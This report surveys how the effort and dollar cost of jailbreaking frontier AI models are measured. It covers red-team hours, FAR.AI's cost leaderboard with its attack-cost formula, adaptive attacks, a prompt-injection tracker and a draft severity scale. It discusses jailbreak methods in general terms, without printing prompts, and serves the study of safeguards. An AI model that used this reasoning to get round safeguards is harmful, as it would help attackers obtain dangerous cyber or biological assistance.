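Researchers measure effort in expert hours, queries, dollars, or the success rate within a fixed number of attempts. The ranking of attacks can depend on which measure they use. Suppose an expert spends a 40-hour week planning and then jailbreaks a homework assistant with ten messages, while a program does it overnight with 100,000. The expert uses far fewer queries but far more human time. At $100 an hour and 5 cents a message, the expert's attack costs about $4,000 and the program's costs $5,000. If the price falls to 3 cents a message, the program's attack costs $3,000, less than the expert's.

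Expert hours include human work that a count of queries misses, but the number of hours depends on who the expert is. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, called time a "pretty rough metric". Expert hours also leave out the work that machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of the institute's experts using their own software to send a chatbot thousands of automated messages before it complied.

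The success rate within a fixed number of attempts is easier to compare between models, if every test uses the same attacks. In May 2024 the institute reported that four leading chatbots gave harmful answers in 90–100% of cases when researchers tried the same attack patterns five times in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

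Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can make many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the two prompt-injection competitions. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rate rises more and more slowly as attempts are added, as it did when Hughes and colleagues repeated jailbreaks thousands of times. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor predictor of the rate after 100.

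### The institute's measurements in hours

UK AISI compared how well two unnamed models, released six months apart, resisted requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

The expert, however, broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public and had to invent a new one for the later model. Much of the 40-fold difference may come from blocking known attacks, which is useful but doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder. The figure also comes from a single comparison between two models.

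Progress has been uneven across types of harm and across developers. Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Developers have concentrated on biology, and some filters cover nothing else. UK AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to protect, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer honest users.

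Models' capability was only weakly related to how well they resisted attacks from the institute's 2025 competition with Gray Swan, although one might expect models that understand requests better to resist better. The institute compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. If the comparison covered all 22 models in the competition, a link that weak could easily have arisen by chance.

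Davies concluded that the large gains come from companies' investment in safeguards, not from smarter models. The evidence fits this well, since the same model, with the same general capability, can be 30 times harder to jailbreak in one domain than in another. But it doesn't rule out a modest benefit to defenders from capability, which could be hidden by other differences in training and safeguards between the models in the competition.

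In 2026 the institute also published results on cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

The institute's work on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows why the reported time for an attack means little unless success is defined. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the red team had a jailbreak for single malicious questions within a few hours. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes let the model use tools to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Depending on the definition of success, the same test could be reported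 as taking a few hours, taking more than two days, or not yet finished.

### What $58 buys

The most detailed dollar estimates come from FAR.AI, a non-profit whose staff include Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, two of the researchers who attacked KataGo. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four developers in June and July 2026.

Researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tried 1,500 combinations on each model. A program chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

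The harmful requests fell into five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, and a combination counted as a universal jailbreak in a domain if it worked on at least 75% of them. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on a few requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than half of these. The table counts every combination that was universal in at least one domain.

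| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The first two costs are the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each cost by that number gives a total search cost of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

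An average like this can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 successes may be minor variations on a few ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker tries each combination eight times, then tests the promising ones 95 more times. Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, one combination in ten passes the first check, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination and tests about 50 combinations to find a universal one, so the search takes 875 attempts and costs $17.50. If the successes are so similar that the correction is 2, the cost doubles to $35.

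Finding a universal jailbreak with this method cost $102–206 on Grok and $307–581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. But in biology, the random search found none on any of the four models.

The two methods rank the models in the same order but can rank domains differently. In FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cyber is Grok's weakest domain, at $24. In the second estimate, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The correction for near-duplicates may explain part of this reversal, since an average counts every variation as a separate success.

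The cost also depends on the attacker's strategy. An attacker who skipped the first check and tested every combination in full would pay about five to eleven times as much.

Unlike the other figures, $14,200 is a minimum cost. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 would, and the minimum is calculated from that limit. Grok and Gemini have the same minimum for biology as Fable 5 and Sol have for every domain. The figure therefore mostly reflects the size of the test, and it can't show which of the unbroken models is stronger or whether either would withstand a much longer attack.

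These prices exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's software and of losing accounts that a provider closes. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for both. However, the automatic graders missed about 24% of the successes that people identified, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher and the cost lower.

### What the expert added

The counts understate the value of expertise because the expert made only half as many combinations as the program. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the program's random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

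The expert had not tailored the attacks to any model. The skill was mainly in knowing which familiar techniques tend to work and leaving out the rest. When the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain are ranked by success rate, the expert's attacks and the random ones produce almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be an identical order. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new kinds.

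Much of the skill could therefore be passed on in a short list of effective techniques. But only one red-teamer took part, so we can't tell from the experiment how much results vary between experts.

The expert's combinations had a higher average success rate than the random ones on every model, but neither approach produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol. Perhaps the developers of those two models had already blocked most of the techniques on the list. The experiment did not test the ability to invent new attacks, which is a different skill from choosing well among old ones.

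### Why fixed attacks set only a minimum

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target model's responses, because running these searches for every request would have cost too much. Gleave acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. FAR.AI calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that passes may still be vulnerable to other methods.

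FAR.AI also tried its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, although the institute's experts had developed one in six hours. OpenAI had updated the safeguards between the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact. GPT-5.6 Sol also passed FAR.AI's test, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

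*aiXamine* (2026), a collection of safety tests, allows a more direct comparison because it tests the same models against both fixed attacks and an adaptive one. The adaptive attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting a request based on the target's replies. The *aiXamine* scores in the table run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more resistance.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive attack |
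|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99 |

Grok 4.1 looks as safe as Claude 4.5 when tested only on the fixed jailbreaks. PAIR, an adaptive attack, shows a clear difference between them, as adaptive attacks did among the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. A high score against PAIR is still only a minimum standard of safety, because PAIR is one of many adaptive methods.

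Qwen's near-perfect scores also show how much the difficulty and expense of an attack depend on access to the model's weights. Qwen3.5-27B's weights are public, and UK AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from such models, so someone who downloads it doesn't need to look for a jailbreak.

An attacker who can choose among models may pay the lowest price on the list. If Fable 5 refuses, Grok 4.5 may answer for $58. Having a choice of models helps less when only the best-protected model has the ability the attacker needs. The price of misuse therefore depends on both which models can do the job and how well each one resists attack.

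### A tracker for planted instructions

Jailbreak scores don't show how a model handles prompt injection. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 tests that cover prompt injection and other hazards. According to iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, attackers compromised the best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. The worst performer was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, at 94.3%.

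The gap is even wider for a single attack. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, a 2.3% success rate within 15 attacks would mean about 0.16% per attack, and 94.3% would mean about 17%. The two models would differ by a factor of about 110 per attack, compared with 41 over 15 attacks. Rates near 100% can't rise much further, so allowing many attempts makes weak models look more alike.

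Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Companies that run open-weight models themselves may have to add the safeguards that a closed model's developer would normally provide. The tracker also found that protection against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which a single-attempt test would miss.

Gray Swan is a start-up with a commercial interest in AI security, and it works with some of the companies it ranks. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote Dziemian and colleagues' study of its second competition, and Gray Swan developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia came last, which suggests that the partnership did not bias the results in its favour, but a company that works on AI security can also benefit when models look unsafe. The best check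 would be for an organisation without such ties to repeat the tests.

### Claude Fable 5 and the severity of a jailbreak

An easy jailbreak may give an attacker nothing of value, so how serious it is depends on more than the effort it takes. Governments and developers had no agreed way to judge the seriousness of a jailbreak when the issue became urgent in June 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the same cause.

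The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that this was a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

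This argument is strong on the material in Amazon's report but weaker on what the government may have feared, that someone could extend the bypass to tasks only Fable 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any such ability, but it had a commercial interest in putting the model back on sale, and a failure to extend the bypass in two weeks doesn't prove that nobody could. The UK institute's partial success that same week suggests that the broader worry was reasonable, even if Amazon's finding was minor.

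The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

### Rating jailbreaks from 0 to 3

In July Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a similar draft for the whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

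| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | About as much help as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person must steer it | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
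| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating.

The scale scores how hard a jailbreak is to find separately from how hard it is to use. FAR.AI's $58 and the institute's six hours measure only how hard it is to find. A jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find might take a novice a minute to copy. If the expert publishes it, its score for ease of discovery rises to 3 even though the model hasn't changed.

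A jailbreak's capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

Rating jailbreaks by the help they add beyond what attackers can get elsewhere makes sense for deciding which to fix first, since blocking help that is already available achieves little. But it means one developer's weak safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak found on another developer's model. If three companies release equally capable models and one is easy to jailbreak, a jailbreak of either of the others may count as no gain. Each company could then cite its competitors' failures as a reason not to fix its own.

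Developers also have a stake in how the scale works, because it will rate the failures of their own products. Anthropic proposed its version within weeks of the Fable 5 dispute, and if Anthropic's account of that case is right, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain. The Forum is taking comments on its draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.
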